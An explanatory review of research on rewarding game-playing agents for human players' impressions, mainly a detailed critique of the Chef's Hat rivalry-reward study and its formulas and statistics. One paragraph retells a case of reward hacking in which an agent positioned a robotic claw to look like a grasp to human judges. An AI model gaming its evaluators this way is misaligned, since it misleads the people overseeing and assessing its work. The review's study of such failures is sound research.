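# Training game-playing agents to shape how human players perceive them

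## What it means to reward an agent for how a player sees it

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game, against people or alongside them. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The program tries moves, receives a numerical reward that depends on how the game goes, and over many games learns to choose moves that bring more reward. The reward is usually for winning or scoring points. In a smaller line of research, it also depends on the impression the agent makes on the human player. The aim may be for the player to see the agent as a rival, like it, trust it, mistake it for a person or feel happier in its company.

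One reason to try this is that an agent can be good at winning without being good to play with. Barros, Tanevska and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Rivalry in Reinforcement Learning for a Competitive Game*, complained that research on agents for Go and StarCraft had concentrated on beating people and hardly looked at how the agents affected them. They also worried that a person who feels no rivalry will lose interest and play badly, which is a practical problem if the agent is supposed to learn from that person. There is some evidence from cooperative play too. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players cannot see their own cards, with a range of artificial partners. The final score only weakly predicted how much people liked the partner. This is a little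 surprising, because Hanabi players can communicate only through a small set of hints and so have little besides the score to judge a partner by.

### Learning a card game from its reward

Chef's Hat is a four-player card game designed for experiments with robots at the table. Each player starts with 17 cards, which stand for pizza ingredients, and tries to be the first to get rid of them. On each turn, a player either passes or discards cards, following rules about which cards can go on top of others. The winner becomes the chef for the next round, and the others become sous-chef, waiter and dishwasher. These roles give some players a slight advantage. *Reading the Table* (2026) describes the game as fast, with friendly banter and plenty of guessing about other people's hands.

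*Learning from Learners* (Barros, Tanevska and Sciutti, 2020) describes agents trained to play a card game. On each turn, the agent sees a *state*, which consists of 28 numbers representing the cards in its hand and on the table. It has 200 possible *actions*, made up of 199 different discards (one card of value 1 is one action, three of them with a joker is another) and a pass. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is 1 if the action wins the game and −0.01 otherwise. A win on the agent's tenth move therefore brings a total reward of 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91, and a loss after ten moves brings −0.10. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes that rule.

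The agent has to learn for itself which discards are good. In the simplest version of the method, it keeps an estimate, for each action in each state, of the total reward still to come. At first it mostly plays random legal moves. After each move, it adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the next state, and shifts the old estimate slightly towards that sum. A move that wins at once soon has an estimate near 1. The estimate for a move that reliably leads to a position where the agent can win at once drifts towards 0.99, the one before it towards 0.98, and so on back through the game. Most implementations also discount distant rewards a bit. As the estimates get better, the agent relies on them more and plays fewer random moves.

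After 1,000 training games against three opponents that moved at random, the best of the team's three algorithms won about 83% of games, compared with an even share of 25%. In another training routine, the same algorithm played largely against versions of itself for 50 generations of 1,000 games each. When agents from different stages of training played each other, the last generation won about 40% of games, the 25th won 33%, the first won 17%, and an agent trained only against random opponents won 10%.

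Barros and colleagues rewarded the agent only for winning. Untrained agents often attempt illegal discards, and the team blocked these moves outright instead of penalising them. They expected that a reward for both winning and playing legally would make learning unstable and unfocused. Rewarding the agent for a player's impression also adds a second goal, but the rules of a game don't list the moves that make a bad impression, so designers can't block them in the same way.

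A narrow reward also leaves much of the agent's behaviour undetermined. Two of the algorithms, Deep Q-Learning and Proximal Policy Optimization, were both effective at winning but developed different habits. Against random opponents, Deep Q-Learning's estimates tended to favour one clear best action late in the game, while Proximal Policy Optimization's did so early on. A human player might well find one of them more threatening or more fun than the other, but the reward does not depend on that.

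### Adding the player's impression

The simplest way to make it count is to add a second part to the reward:

R = R_task + w × P

R_task is the task reward, which depends on the game itself. P is a number that measures or estimates what the player thinks or feels about the agent, and the weight w sets how much it counts. The product w × P is the perception term. Barros (2022), in *Incorporating Rivalry in Reinforcement Learning for a Competitive Game*, tested a rivalry reward of this form with human players. When w = 0, the agent just plays to win. A negative w rewards the agent for lowering P, which can also interest researchers. The 2020 plan for the rivalry experiment, for example, included agents that would try to lower rivalry as well as agents that would try to raise it.

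Suppose an agent has to choose between two moves. Move A wins the game with probability 0.6 and has a likeability score of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Move B wins with probability 0.5 and scores 0.9. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and ignore the small penalty for each move. The expected rewards are

A: 0.6 + 0.2w

B: 0.5 + 0.9w

Without the perception term, A scores 0.1 higher than B. B scores higher when 0.5 + 0.9w > 0.6 + 0.2w, which simplifies to w > 1/7 (about 0.143). At w = 0.1, the totals are 0.62 for A and 0.59 for B, so the agent plays A. At w = 0.2, they are 0.64 and 0.68, so it plays B and, over many such choices, loses about one more game in ten than it would have by playing A.

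The weight sets how much of a win each point of likeability is worth. At w = 1/7, a full point is worth a seventh of a win. The value of w therefore means little without the scale used for P. If the same players had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 5, the scores would be 1 and 4.5, and the agent would switch at w = 1/35. How often the agent receives P also matters. With w = 0.1, a score of 0.5 on each of 20 turns adds up to 1, as much as winning the game.

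If two moves are equally likely to win, any positive weight on the player's impression will make the agent choose the move that leaves the better impression, without reducing its chance of winning. A game like Chef's Hat may leave quite a lot of room for such improvements, since agents of similar strength can play so differently. The agent has to trade some of its chance of winning for a better impression only after it has made these improvements.

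This assumes that P is right. Suppose players' real liking for move B is 0.3, but P estimates it at 0.9. At w = 0.2 the agent still plays B. It gives up 0.1 of a win for a real gain in liking of 0.1, which is worth only 0.02 of a win at the weight the designer chose.

### Where the number comes from

The most direct source of P is the player. Either the player rates each finished game and the rating goes into the reward, or a camera records the player's face and software scores the expression. But reinforcement learning needs many games. The self-play routine for Chef's Hat used 50,000 per algorithm. At ten minutes a game, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to play and rate them all. Siu and colleagues consider direct human feedback almost never practical during this kind of training.

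A perception predictor avoids this problem. Researchers first have a limited number of people play against some agents and rate them. They then fit a model that predicts a person's rating from behaviour (or sensor data), and use its output as P for as many games as they like. But the agent now learns from the model's predictions, including its errors. The agent's behaviour will also change during training, possibly into something none of the original players saw, in which case the model has to extrapolate.

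Siu and colleagues looked for a property of an agent's play that a computer can measure without human players and that correlates with how much people like the agent. They had each of the Hanabi agents play 125 games with every other agent, and recorded scores, the variety of each agent's actions and how often it made an obviously bad move, such as discarding a card it knew to be playable. Then they compared these measures with people's opinions of eight of the agents. The variety of an agent's actions, its avoidance of moves that look irrational and its ability to work with other AI agents all predicted people's preferences better than the final score it reached with a human. They suggest that such measures could one day shape a reward, but they did not train an agent on one. I expect that to be harder than it sounds, because a correlation across eight existing agents may not hold once an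 agent is trained to optimize the measure.

A designer can also train an agent to make a certain impression without collecting human opinions, by rewarding conduct that people tend to read that way. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) did this with Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Some agents were rewarded only for their own points. Others were rewarded for balancing their own points against the other player's, and these learned to leave the other player's coins alone. People who later played with both kinds saw the second as much warmer, meaning better-intentioned towards them. Here P is calculated from game points, and the link from points to warmth is the designer's assumption about human psychology, which only an experiment with people can check.

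Finally, the player's view of an agent can shape what the agent does even when the reward contains no perception term (w = 0). If a player follows advice only when they trust the agent, and the team scores only when the player follows good advice, an agent that models the player's beliefs can learn to build trust to raise the score. But trust itself earns no reward, so where a less trusting player would bring more points, the same training would favour losing that trust.

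### Similar methods with other aims

A perception term rewards an agent for the player's opinion of it because that opinion is part of what the designer wants. This is easy to confuse with using people's feedback as a reward to teach an agent a task, which is often done. In an experiment published by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, a person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Facial expressions can also provide this feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with people training an agent to play a game, and it measures success by the agent's score, which is essentially how many levels the agent can finish. The trainers' opinion of the agent was a means of improving that score.

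Researchers who mean to reward a behavior can end up rewarding the appearance of it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case in which an agent was trained to grasp an object with a robotic claw, and human judges saw its attempts from a single camera. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

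Rewards for a playing style look even more similar when written as a formula. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) adds a weighted sum of style rewards to a task reward, as above. In the racing game Gran Turismo, the styles include saving tyres, saving fuel and driving aggressively. The agent trains across a range of weights and takes them as an input, so a user can change the style afterwards without retraining. There is a trade-off here too, because a car that spares its tyres is slower. But the computer reads tyre wear from the game, so the reward is the same whether or not anybody notices how the car is driving. Aggressiveness is less clear. The designers set it through a penalty zone around other cars. If they chose the zone's size because of how human drivers would perceive the agent, they would be trying to shape an impression indirectly,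 and their success would depend on what those drivers perceived.

Opponent shaping, in which one learning agent acts to steer what another learns, has little to do with impressions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with language models in simple repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaping agent updated only after five such blocks, based on its total payoff, so its training accounted for how its moves affected the opponent's later behaviour. The shaping agent led opponents into positions it could exploit and, in cooperative games, towards outcomes that were better for both. Its reward was its own payoff throughout, and it changed the opponent's policy without either agent needing to form a view of the other.

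### Measuring an impression

Every approach requires finding out at some point what players think of the agent. Rating scales are easy to use and give a number immediately. McKee and colleagues asked players after each round how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" the other player had been, on five-point scales, and combined the answers into one score for warmth and one for competence. The answers were fairly stable when the same person rated the same agent three times, with a consistency of 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent", where 1 would be perfect agreement. There are more elaborate questionnaires for cooperation. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed one scale for how cooperative a partner seems within a single task and another for the sense of being a team. They tested both on 409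 people across three studies, one of which used a cooperative card game, and the scores distinguished better partners from worse ones.

One weakness of ratings is that people judge an agent against what they have seen before. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, showed a total of 900 people videos of agents playing Atari games. Everyone rated a middling agent, but some had just watched a beginner and others an expert. In all three games examined, the middling agent got higher ratings after the beginner and lower ratings after the expert. An agent that learns from ratings may therefore be judged against its own past performance. When the researchers simulated trainers who marked an agent down in this way as it improved, its performance fell by up to 98 per cent. The experiment tested ratings of skill. It seems plausible that liking works the same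 way, but that is a further assumption. If so, a friendly move would receive lower ratings as the player got used to friendliness, and P would shift even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

People may also give the answers that they think the researcher wants, a problem known as experimenter demand. The form of the question matters too, because a forced choice produces a winner even when no candidate is convincing. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent and had to pick the most human-like. Nine picked the agent that combined a language model for planning with reinforcement learning for execution, but no agent scored above the neutral midpoint when players rated human-likeness on a scale.

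Interviews and written comments can reveal reactions that no one thought to measure with a rating scale. Players of Coins described guilt at taking coins from the generous agents, and one wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish one. A warmth score would not have shown the guilt, since a player can rate an agent as very warm and still feel bad about having exploited it. But comments are hard to turn into a reward and often come from very few people. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) quotes an experienced player who found a trained goalkeeper more realistic and more enjoyable than the game's built-in one. The comparison was careful, with 400 games in which the player did not know which goalkeeper was used, but it reflects only one person's taste.

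The remaining method is to watch what players do when they are free to leave. In the last of their three studies, McKee and colleagues had 301 people play one round of Coins with a single agent and then choose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The points were worth real money, so the choice had a cost, which makes it a revealed preference and leaves less room for polite answers. People's choices fitted well with what people had said in the earlier studies. But a choice like this mixes several motives. Someone may come back because the agent was pleasant or because it was easy to take advantage of. The choice also depends on the alternative, since people who prefer an agent to playing alone might still prefer a human partner to the agent. And each person made only one choice, which left about 75 choices for each of the four agents, so a gap of ten percentage points between two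 agents could easily have been chance.

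## How rivalry was turned into a number and put into the reward

Barros, Özge Nilay Yalçın, Ana Tanevska and Alessandra Sciutti estimated rivalry from its causes rather than asking players whether they saw an agent as a rival. They started from a psychological theory about what causes rivalry between people, measured versions of those causes, and averaged them into a score. The score is therefore a prediction that a player ought to feel rivalry, and it depends on both the theory and how the team translated it into numbers. The theory has decent evidence behind it, but the translation has several problems, including one that reverses what the theory predicts.

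### What makes a rival

The theory comes from Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*. They treat rivalry as a relationship with a particular opponent, in which a person cares more about the result than money, reputation or other tangible stakes would explain. It can be one-sided. They argue that rivalry grows with how similar two competitors are, how often they have competed, and how close their contests have been. People tend to judge their ability against others of similar ability, so losing to a similar opponent hurts more. After a narrow defeat, people also tend to think about how the game might have gone differently, so it stays on their minds longer.

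They tested this on American college basketball, where teams play in regional leagues called conferences. They asked 421 student sportswriters to rate how much of a rival every other team in the conference was to their own, from 0 ("not a rival") to 10 ("fierce rival"). They dropped the writers who knew little about the team or disagreed strongly with their colleagues, which left 362 writers at 71 universities. Players and coaches at 11 of the universities answered the same question, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the sportswriters'.

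About half of the variation in the ratings (50.4%) came from the particular pairing of teams. For example, Oregon State's writers gave the University of Oregon a full 10, although they gave their opponents 5.5 on average and Oregon's opponents gave it about 5.3 on average. Another 26% came from the team being rated, because successful teams drew more rivalry from everybody. Less than 5% came from the team doing the rating, so hardly any teams felt unusually strong rivalry towards opponents in general. The rest came from disagreement between writers at the same university.

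All three proposed causes predicted which teams were stronger rivals. Rivalry ratings were about 0.4 points lower for each extra hundred miles between two teams' stadiums, and 2.4 points higher when the teams were in the same state. Ratings were also higher for teams that had similar records over their history, had played each other more often, or had split their games more evenly. When Kilduff and colleagues analyzed evenness of results and similarity of record together, only evenness still had a clear effect, but the two are so closely correlated (0.71) that their effects are hard to separate.

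These are correlations from a single sport, and some of them have other explanations. Neighbouring teams compete for the same fans and recruits, so their games may have higher tangible stakes. Conferences may also schedule more games between teams that are already rivals. But tangible stakes would not easily explain the effect of close results from decades ago.

Rivalry also seemed to make teams try a little harder. The analysis covered 563 games from the 2005–06 season and focused on defence, which coaches think depends more on effort than shooting does. When rivalry was one standard deviation higher, the two teams together blocked 0.33 more shots per game (about 4.5%) and scored 1.25 fewer points per 100 possessions (about 1.2%). Better defence is a likelier explanation for the lower scoring than choking under pressure, because free throws, which nobody is allowed to defend, were about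 as accurate as usual. Steals did not clearly change.

Kilduff and colleagues suspected that rivalry might also lead people to sacrifice their own gains to hurt a rival, take excessive risks or cheat. Their example was British Airways, which admitted to a "dirty tricks" campaign against Virgin Atlantic that included calling Virgin's customers to tell them their flights had been cancelled. The researchers had little opportunity to test this in basketball because its rules are strict. If they were right, an agent designed to provoke rivalry could lead players to do these things as well as try harder.

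### The score for a human player

Barros and the team turned the theory into four formulas. The subscript h stands for the human player and a for the agent:

S = √[(ag_h − ag_a)² + (ct_h − ct_a)² + (cm_h − cm_a)²]

C = C_h

P = (points_h − points_a) / 15

R = (S + C + P) / 3

S is meant to capture how similar the player and the agent are in agency (ag, roughly drive and assertiveness), competence (ct) and communion (cm, concern for others). Before the game, players rated themselves from 1 to 5 on twelve adjectives, such as "ambitious", "intelligent" and "compassionate". Afterwards they rated each opponent on the same adjectives. They knew the agents only as Evan, Dylan and Frankie, so they had to judge them mostly by the cards each one played. The team averaged the ratings in groups of four to get a score for each trait.

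C is how competitive the player says they are when playing games. P compares the points the two sides earned. R, the rivalry score, is the average of the three parts.

The rivalry score omits one of the three causes in the original theory and redefines another. It leaves out repeated competition, which is understandable in an experiment where people play one short game against agents they have never met. It includes "competitiveness", but as a personality trait, whereas Kilduff and colleagues used the word for how evenly matched two opponents had been.

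This is quite a big change from the basketball study, where a team's general tendency to feel rivalry explained almost nothing. The tendency may matter more among people who play a card game online, since they probably differ in competitiveness more than college teams do. But a player's C is the same for every agent at the table, so while it can make one player's scores higher than another's, it can't make one agent more of a rival than another. An agent can't change C either, because it comes from an answer the player gives before the first card is dealt.

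### The score inside the agent

An agent cannot give out a questionnaire after each match, so for training the team built a second version of the score that the agent can calculate by itself while playing. It has the same three parts, but each is measured from the agent's side.

Measuring similarity requires the player's traits, so the team trained a neural network to infer them from play. The input is a series of moves, each paired with the cards on the board at the time. The team tried series of 3, 5, 10 and 15 moves. The training data were about 16,000 such pairs from the first experiment, in which 28 people each played a game against three agents. The team labeled each pair with the average of three ratings of whoever had made the move: "decisive", "innovative" and "creative". The players rated both themselves and the agents. Over 30 runs, each with 70% of the data for training and 30%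 for testing, the network was right 83% of the time on average.

The agent then compares the inferred traits with its own. Each type of agent has a fixed set of numbers for its own traits, taken from what players in the first experiment thought of it.

The formula includes agency, competence and communion, but none of the three labels relates to communion, so the network's estimate doesn't account for an opponent's warmth. Averaging the labels loses more information, because a decisive player with no creativity and a creative but indecisive player can get the same score.

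The 83% is also hard to interpret. If the team split the pairs at random, moves by the same player would appear in both the training data and the test data, and the network could do well by recognising that player's habits. It might then do much worse when the agent meets a new opponent. Agents also occupied three of the four seats in every game, so a good part of the data may show how agents play rather than how people do.

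For competitiveness, the team measured the agent's confidence that it would win. They used a logarithm to convert the agent's reward estimate for each chosen move into a probability of winning, then averaged these probabilities over the moves in the game. The third part, relative performance, is the same comparison of points as before, but from the agent's perspective. Presumably the agent's points now come first, so this part rises when the agent is ahead.

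Suppose the network estimates the player's traits at 0.8 and the agent's own traits are 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is 0.2. The agent's average confidence is 0.5. The agent has 6 points and the player has 9, which gives (6 − 9)/(6 + 9) = −0.2. The sum of the three parts is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Barros describes the agent's rivalry score as the mean of the three parts, but the printed equation adds them without dividing by three. The score is 0.5 by the equation and about 0.17 by the description. With the weight of 0.2 that the team eventually chose, the rivalry term adds either 0.1 or about 0.03 to the reward, compared with 1 for a win. If the agent received the larger amount on every move, it might get more reward by prolonging matches.

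A more basic problem is that this score includes no estimate of what the current player thinks of the agent. The first part estimates what the player is like, the second is the agent's confidence, which the player never sees, and the third is the state of the game. People's opinions of the agent enter only through its fixed traits, which come from earlier players and do not change with the agent's behavior. The agent can change the similarity part only by getting the player to play differently.

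The score thus describes how much of a rival the player should be to the agent. The researchers hoped that rewarding the agent with this score would make it behave like a rival and that people would recognise it as one. Evidence from college basketball gives this some support, because rivalry there was largely mutual. After Kilduff and colleagues adjusted for each team's general tendencies, the feelings of the two teams in a pair correlated at 0.85. But those teams had a long shared history, and both had feelings about it. The agent instead calculates a score, and only an experiment with people can show whether that affects how they see the agent.

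Two of the three parts also go up when the agent is winning or expects to win, and the task reward already reinforces winning. An agent trained on the combined reward might therefore become a stronger player, or just a more confident one, without learning anything specific to rivalry.

The confidence part could also create a feedback loop. If the reward includes a bonus for confidence, and the agent calculates confidence from its estimates of future reward, then higher estimates bring a larger reward, which raises the estimates again. The conversion into a probability would limit this, since a probability cannot exceed 1, but an estimate that includes the bonus no longer measures only the chance of winning.

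### How the team chose 0.2

The final reward is

R_total = R_task + 0.2 × R_h

where R_h is the rivalry score calculated by the agent. The team wanted the weight to be large enough to change how the agent played, without making it forget about winning.

To find the weight, they ran 1,000 simulated games in which the agent faced a copy of itself and two other agents. During these games, they adjusted the weight to raise the rivalry score between the two copies while keeping the copies' performance against each other about the same. They stopped at a weight of 0.2, when each copy's rivalry score towards the other had reached its maximum.

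The rivalry term appeared to have little effect on the agent's game score. A Deep Q-Learning agent averaged 1.3 without the term (standard deviation 0.1) and 1.2 with it (standard deviation 0.2). The team concluded that rivalry did not affect the agent's general performance. That is a fair description of such a small difference, although the scores would also fit a modest loss of about 8%.

No people took part in this step. The weight of 0.2 produced the highest calculated score between two copies of a program, but a human player might respond more to a higher or lower weight.

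The use of copies also shows how the team intended the rivalry score to work. They reasoned that it should rise when an agent plays against itself, because the two copies share traits, strategy and level of performance. This reasoning agrees with the psychology but not with the formula.

### Testing the printed formula

S is a distance that is zero when the player and the agent have identical traits and grows as they become more different. The formula adds S to the rivalry score, so an agent that seems less like the player gets a higher score, even though the theory predicts that players feel less rivalry with such an agent.

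Take a player with C = 0.9 and a game with P = 0.1, and put all the traits on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent that seems identical to the player, the score is

(0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33

For an agent at a distance of 0.5, it is

(0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.50

The maximum distance on this scale is √3, or about 1.73, reached when the agent seems to be the player's exact opposite on all three traits. That agent would score 0.91. S tends to influence the total most because it has a wider range than C or P.

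S should be close to zero, its minimum, between two copies of an agent, so any rise in the rivalry score during self-play would have to come from the agents' confidence or their points. In a sample match published by the team, the rival agent's score towards a version of itself without the rivalry reward climbed steadily. The team attributed this to the shared strategy and traits, but under the printed formula, shared traits would have kept the score down.

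P has a similar fault. It is the player's points minus the agent's, so it falls as the agent does better. P is 0.6 if the player wins 9–0, 0.07 if the player wins 9–8, and −0.07 if the agent wins 9–8. An agent that scores nothing therefore counts as more of a rival than one that nearly wins. This conflicts with the findings that close contests build rivalry and that successful teams attract more of it.

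Together, the two faults can give strange results. With C still at 0.9, an agent that seems identical to the player and loses 9–8 gets a score of 0.32, while one that seems very different (a distance of 1) and loses 9–0 gets 0.83.

Both faults are easy to fix in the formula. One could replace S with 1 − S/√3, which is 1 for identical traits and 0 for opposite ones, and replace P with 1 − |gap in points|/9, which is 1 for a tie. The first agent would then score 0.93 and the second 0.44. But the repaired score would still leave out repeated competition and weight its three parts equally for no particular reason. Someone would also have to ask players who their rivals were, as the basketball researchers did, and check the score against their answers.

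The 15 in the formula for P is probably left over from an earlier design. In the 2020 plan, Barros and the team intended each game to run until someone reached 15 points, so dividing by 15 would have kept P between about −1 and 1. In the published experiment, each game ended at 9 points.

It is also not entirely clear what the points are. Barros describes each player's performance as an average over rounds and games rather than a plain total. The documentation of the game software, ChefsHatGYM's *Environment*, defines such a score as points times ten, divided by the number of rounds and then by the number of matches. Someone with 9 points after 3 matches and 30 rounds would score 1.0. If P compares scores like these, dividing by 15 makes it so small that the rivalry score hardly depends on who is winning. For example, a player on 1.0 and an agent on 0.4 would give P = 0.04, which adds about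 0.01 to the rivalry score.

The published paper also contains two versions of the questionnaire scoring. In the main text, competence is the average of ambition, courage, decisiveness and aggressiveness, and agency is the average of intelligence, innovation, organisation and compassion. In the appendix, the first four traits belong to agency, and competence consists of creativity, intelligence, innovation and organisation, which fits the usual meanings of the words better. Swapping the two names doesn't change S, which sums the squares of both gaps, but replacing creativity with compassion does, because compassion is already part of communion and would count twice, while creativity would not count at all.

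These could all be mistakes in the write-up, and the experiment's software may have calculated something more sensible. The published averages offer some evidence of this. In the second experiment, players had an average competitiveness of 0.79 and an average game score of 3.06. One of their opponents, an agent that did not learn during play, had an average performance of 0.41 and an average rivalry score of 0.30. If the players' game score and the agent's performance are on the same scale, P is (3.06 − 0.41)/15, or about 0.18. A rivalry score of 0.30 means that S, C and P add up to 0.90. But C and P alone add up to 0.97, so S would have to be about −0.07, which is impossible because S is a distance. Either the figures are on different scales or the team did not calculate the scores with the formula as printed.

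It remains unknown whether the agent that people played against was rewarded for resembling them or for differing from them, and the published list of agents does not settle the question. The Chef's Hat Player club, the public collection of ready-made agents for the game, includes the original Deep Q-Learning and Proximal Policy Optimization agents, agents trained on data from individual human players, and winners of two Chef's Hat competitions. Its reference list includes the rivalry paper, but the collection has no rivalry agent.

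## Whether Chef's Hat players saw the rewarded agent differently

Barros and colleagues tested the rivalry reward with people who played Chef's Hat online. The agent trained with the reward got a higher rivalry score than the two agents without it, but it was also the best player of the three, and performance is part of the score. Players did not clearly distinguish the rewarded agent from the others when they gave their own opinions, so it is unclear whether anyone felt more rivalry towards it.

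### The game and the 2020 plan

Barros, Bloem and colleagues (2021) write in *You Were Always on My Mind* that Chef's Hat is meant to provoke competition and emotional reactions while keeping each move simple enough for a program. The ingredient cards are numbered from 1 to 11, and the lower numbers are rarer. A player can cover the cards on the table only with lower ones, and must play at least as many as the previous player did. Between matches, the dishwasher gives two cards to the chef, who hands back any two. In the version for the rivalry study, a person played in a web browser against three agents. Players earned 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of finish in each match, and the game ended when someone reached 9.

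*You Were Always on My Mind* reports a test in which ten people played ten games in a row against each of two groups of agents. None of the agents did particularly well, but people's results got worse towards the end against agents that kept learning, which may mean that the agents were adapting to them. This is only a hint, because there were ten players and no statistical test.

In November 2020, Barros and the team published a plan for the rivalry study before collecting any data, which made it harder to fit the hypotheses to the results afterwards. They predicted that agents trained with different learning algorithms would produce different levels of rivalry in human players, and that agents with a rivalry term in their reward could change people's responses on a rivalry scale. To test the second prediction, they planned to compare agents trained to increase rivalry, decrease it or keep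 it steady.

The published study tested only an agent trained to increase rivalry. It also used shorter games and only one of the two learning algorithms for the rewarded agent.

### How players rated agents without the reward

In the first experiment, which was exploratory, each of the 28 players faced a Deep Q-Learning agent, a Proximal Policy Optimization agent and an agent that moved at random. Both learning agents kept learning during the game with a method called COPPER. Agents of this type store their past moves and learn from them repeatedly. COPPER also tracks the opponent and gives more weight to experiences from games in which the agent did better than that opponent.

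The games were short and often one-sided. A player needs at least three matches to reach 9 points, and the average game lasted 3.34 matches. At least two-thirds of the games must therefore have ended after three matches, which is possible only if one player won all three.

The rivalry scores of both learning agents differed from the random agent's (p < 0.001 for each), but not clearly from each other (p = 0.791). Barros took this as confirmation that people notice when an agent has learned a strategy. The players' own ratings give that some support, since players rated the random agent's similarity to themselves differently from the Deep Q-Learning agent's (p = 0.009, meaning a difference this large would be rare if players saw the two alike).

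The evidence from individual adjectives is weaker. Ratings of the agents differed significantly for "decisive" (p = 0.041) and "innovative" (p = 0.049), and nearly so for "creative" (p = 0.066). But the questionnaire had twelve adjectives. If the team tested all of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one result below 0.05 even if players saw no differences. The rewarded agent's estimates of its opponents were based on the same three adjectives.

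None of this really supports the prediction about learning algorithms. The random agent learned nothing, so the gap between it and the others does not show that different ways of learning produce different levels of rivalry. The two learning agents are the relevant comparison, and they got similar scores.

### How they rated the rewarded agent

In the main experiment, people completed 25 games against three Deep Q-Learning agents. One had the rivalry reward and kept learning during the game. Another kept learning with COPPER but had no rivalry reward, and the remaining agent did not learn during the game. Barros reported these averages:

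| Agent | Performance | Rivalry score |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry reward, kept learning | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| No rivalry reward, kept learning | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| No rivalry reward, fixed | 0.41 | 0.30 |

All three rivalry scores differed significantly from one another. The most informative comparison is between the two agents that kept learning, because the rivalry reward was the intended difference between them. That comparison had a p-value of 0.036, which is fairly weak evidence when it is one of three comparisons. If the team had not already corrected for multiple comparisons, a strict correction would raise the p-value to about 0.11.

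The players' opinions of the agents did not show the same pattern. There was no clear difference in how similar to themselves players found the agents (p = 0.457) or in how motivated they were to play with each one (p = 0.9).

These results may also come from fewer people than there were games. Barros reports that 55% of the players were aged 31–50, which would be 11 people out of 20 but 13.75 out of 25. A test comparing human scores between the two studies has 46 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 48 people, or 20 in addition to the original 28. Recalculating that test from the published averages and standard deviations gives an absolute t value of 3.97 for 20 people and 4.23 for 25, and the published value is 3.98. Perhaps a few people played more than once, or some did not complete the questionnaires.

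The similar ratings don't prove that players saw the agents as identical, because even with 25 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in opinion. When 25 players compare two agents, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations is about 80%, and it is lower for smaller differences.

### What the higher score means

Barros concluded that agents trained with the reward "can modulate human responses on a rivalry scale". Whether the data support this depends on which part of the score changed. Only performance clearly differed between the three opponents. The similarity ratings did not, and a player's own competitiveness is the same for every opponent.

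A player who gives all three agents the same ratings has noticed no difference in their character. The agents still get different rivalry scores if they earn different numbers of points, because the performance part of the score comes from the game's records, whether or not the player looked at the scoreboard.

Barros noticed that the rivalry scores followed performance, and took this as confirmation that an agent's performance helps to trigger a sense of rivalry. But the argument is circular. Performance is one of the three things the team averaged to get the score, so a link between the two says nothing about what players felt. (The software presumably did not use the printed formula, which would lower a stronger agent's score.)

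The team asked players how competitive each opponent seemed, a measure closer to rivalry than the trait ratings, but published no results for that question.

The rewarded agent may still have made people feel more rivalry. Kilduff and colleagues found that close contests help create rivals, and this agent gave people a closer contest than the other two did. Human players averaged 3.06. If that is on the same scale as the agents' performance, the rewarded agent scored about half as much as a typical player, and the others roughly a fifth or less. An opponent who sometimes threatens to win may well feel like more of a rival than one who hardly ever does. But a designer could then get the same effect by training a stronger agent to win, with no rivalry term in its reward.

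It is not clear why the rewarded agent played so much better. Adding the rivalry term had made almost no difference in simulated games, but against people the rewarded agent performed more than twice as well as the other agent that kept learning. Its reward may have favoured winning more strongly, since the rivalry term probably also rises when the agent is winning. It may also have had more practice, if the team used the agent from the simulations used to set the weight.

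The agent probably did not learn much from the person it was playing. Barros and the team planned for the agents to update after each match. If they kept to that, an agent in a four-match game would have had three updates before the last match, so it probably had most of its advantage when the game began.

### Did the agent make people play better?

Human players scored an average of 2.25 in the exploratory study and 3.06 in the main experiment. Barros suggested that the rewarded agent had motivated people to play better, as research on rivalry would predict, but conceded that the two groups might simply have differed. The studies used different players, who were not randomly assigned between them.

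People in the main experiment also faced different opponents: three Deep Q-Learning agents, where the earlier players had faced one Deep Q-Learning agent, one Proximal Policy Optimization agent and one random agent. Everyone in the main experiment played against the rewarded agent, so no group faced the same opponents without it. Competitiveness probably does not explain why the later players did better, since they rated themselves as slightly less competitive than the earlier players did (0.79 against 0.89).

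The score may not be a good measure of effort either. A player can earn at most 3 points in a match, so an average of 3.06 cannot be points per match. The performance score in ChefsHatGYM also rises when a match takes fewer rounds, which may explain the figure. If so, people could have scored higher because matches against the new opponents were quicker. The four players always divide six points, so if people instead won more of the points, the agents as a group must have won fewer.

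### Why players' opinions may not have changed

Barros suggested that the agents' card play did not give people enough information to judge their personalities. This is plausible, because people saw three names and a series of discards, and the rules give players few chances to be kind or unkind to a particular person. The clearest chance is probably when the chef chooses which two cards to give back to the dishwasher, but that happens only two or three times in a game of three or four matches.

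People can form strong opinions from moves alone in other games, as the Coins players in McKee and colleagues' experiments did. But in Coins one player can repeatedly hurt another directly, whereas a discard in Chef's Hat usually looks like an attempt to get rid of cards, whatever the agent's reward.

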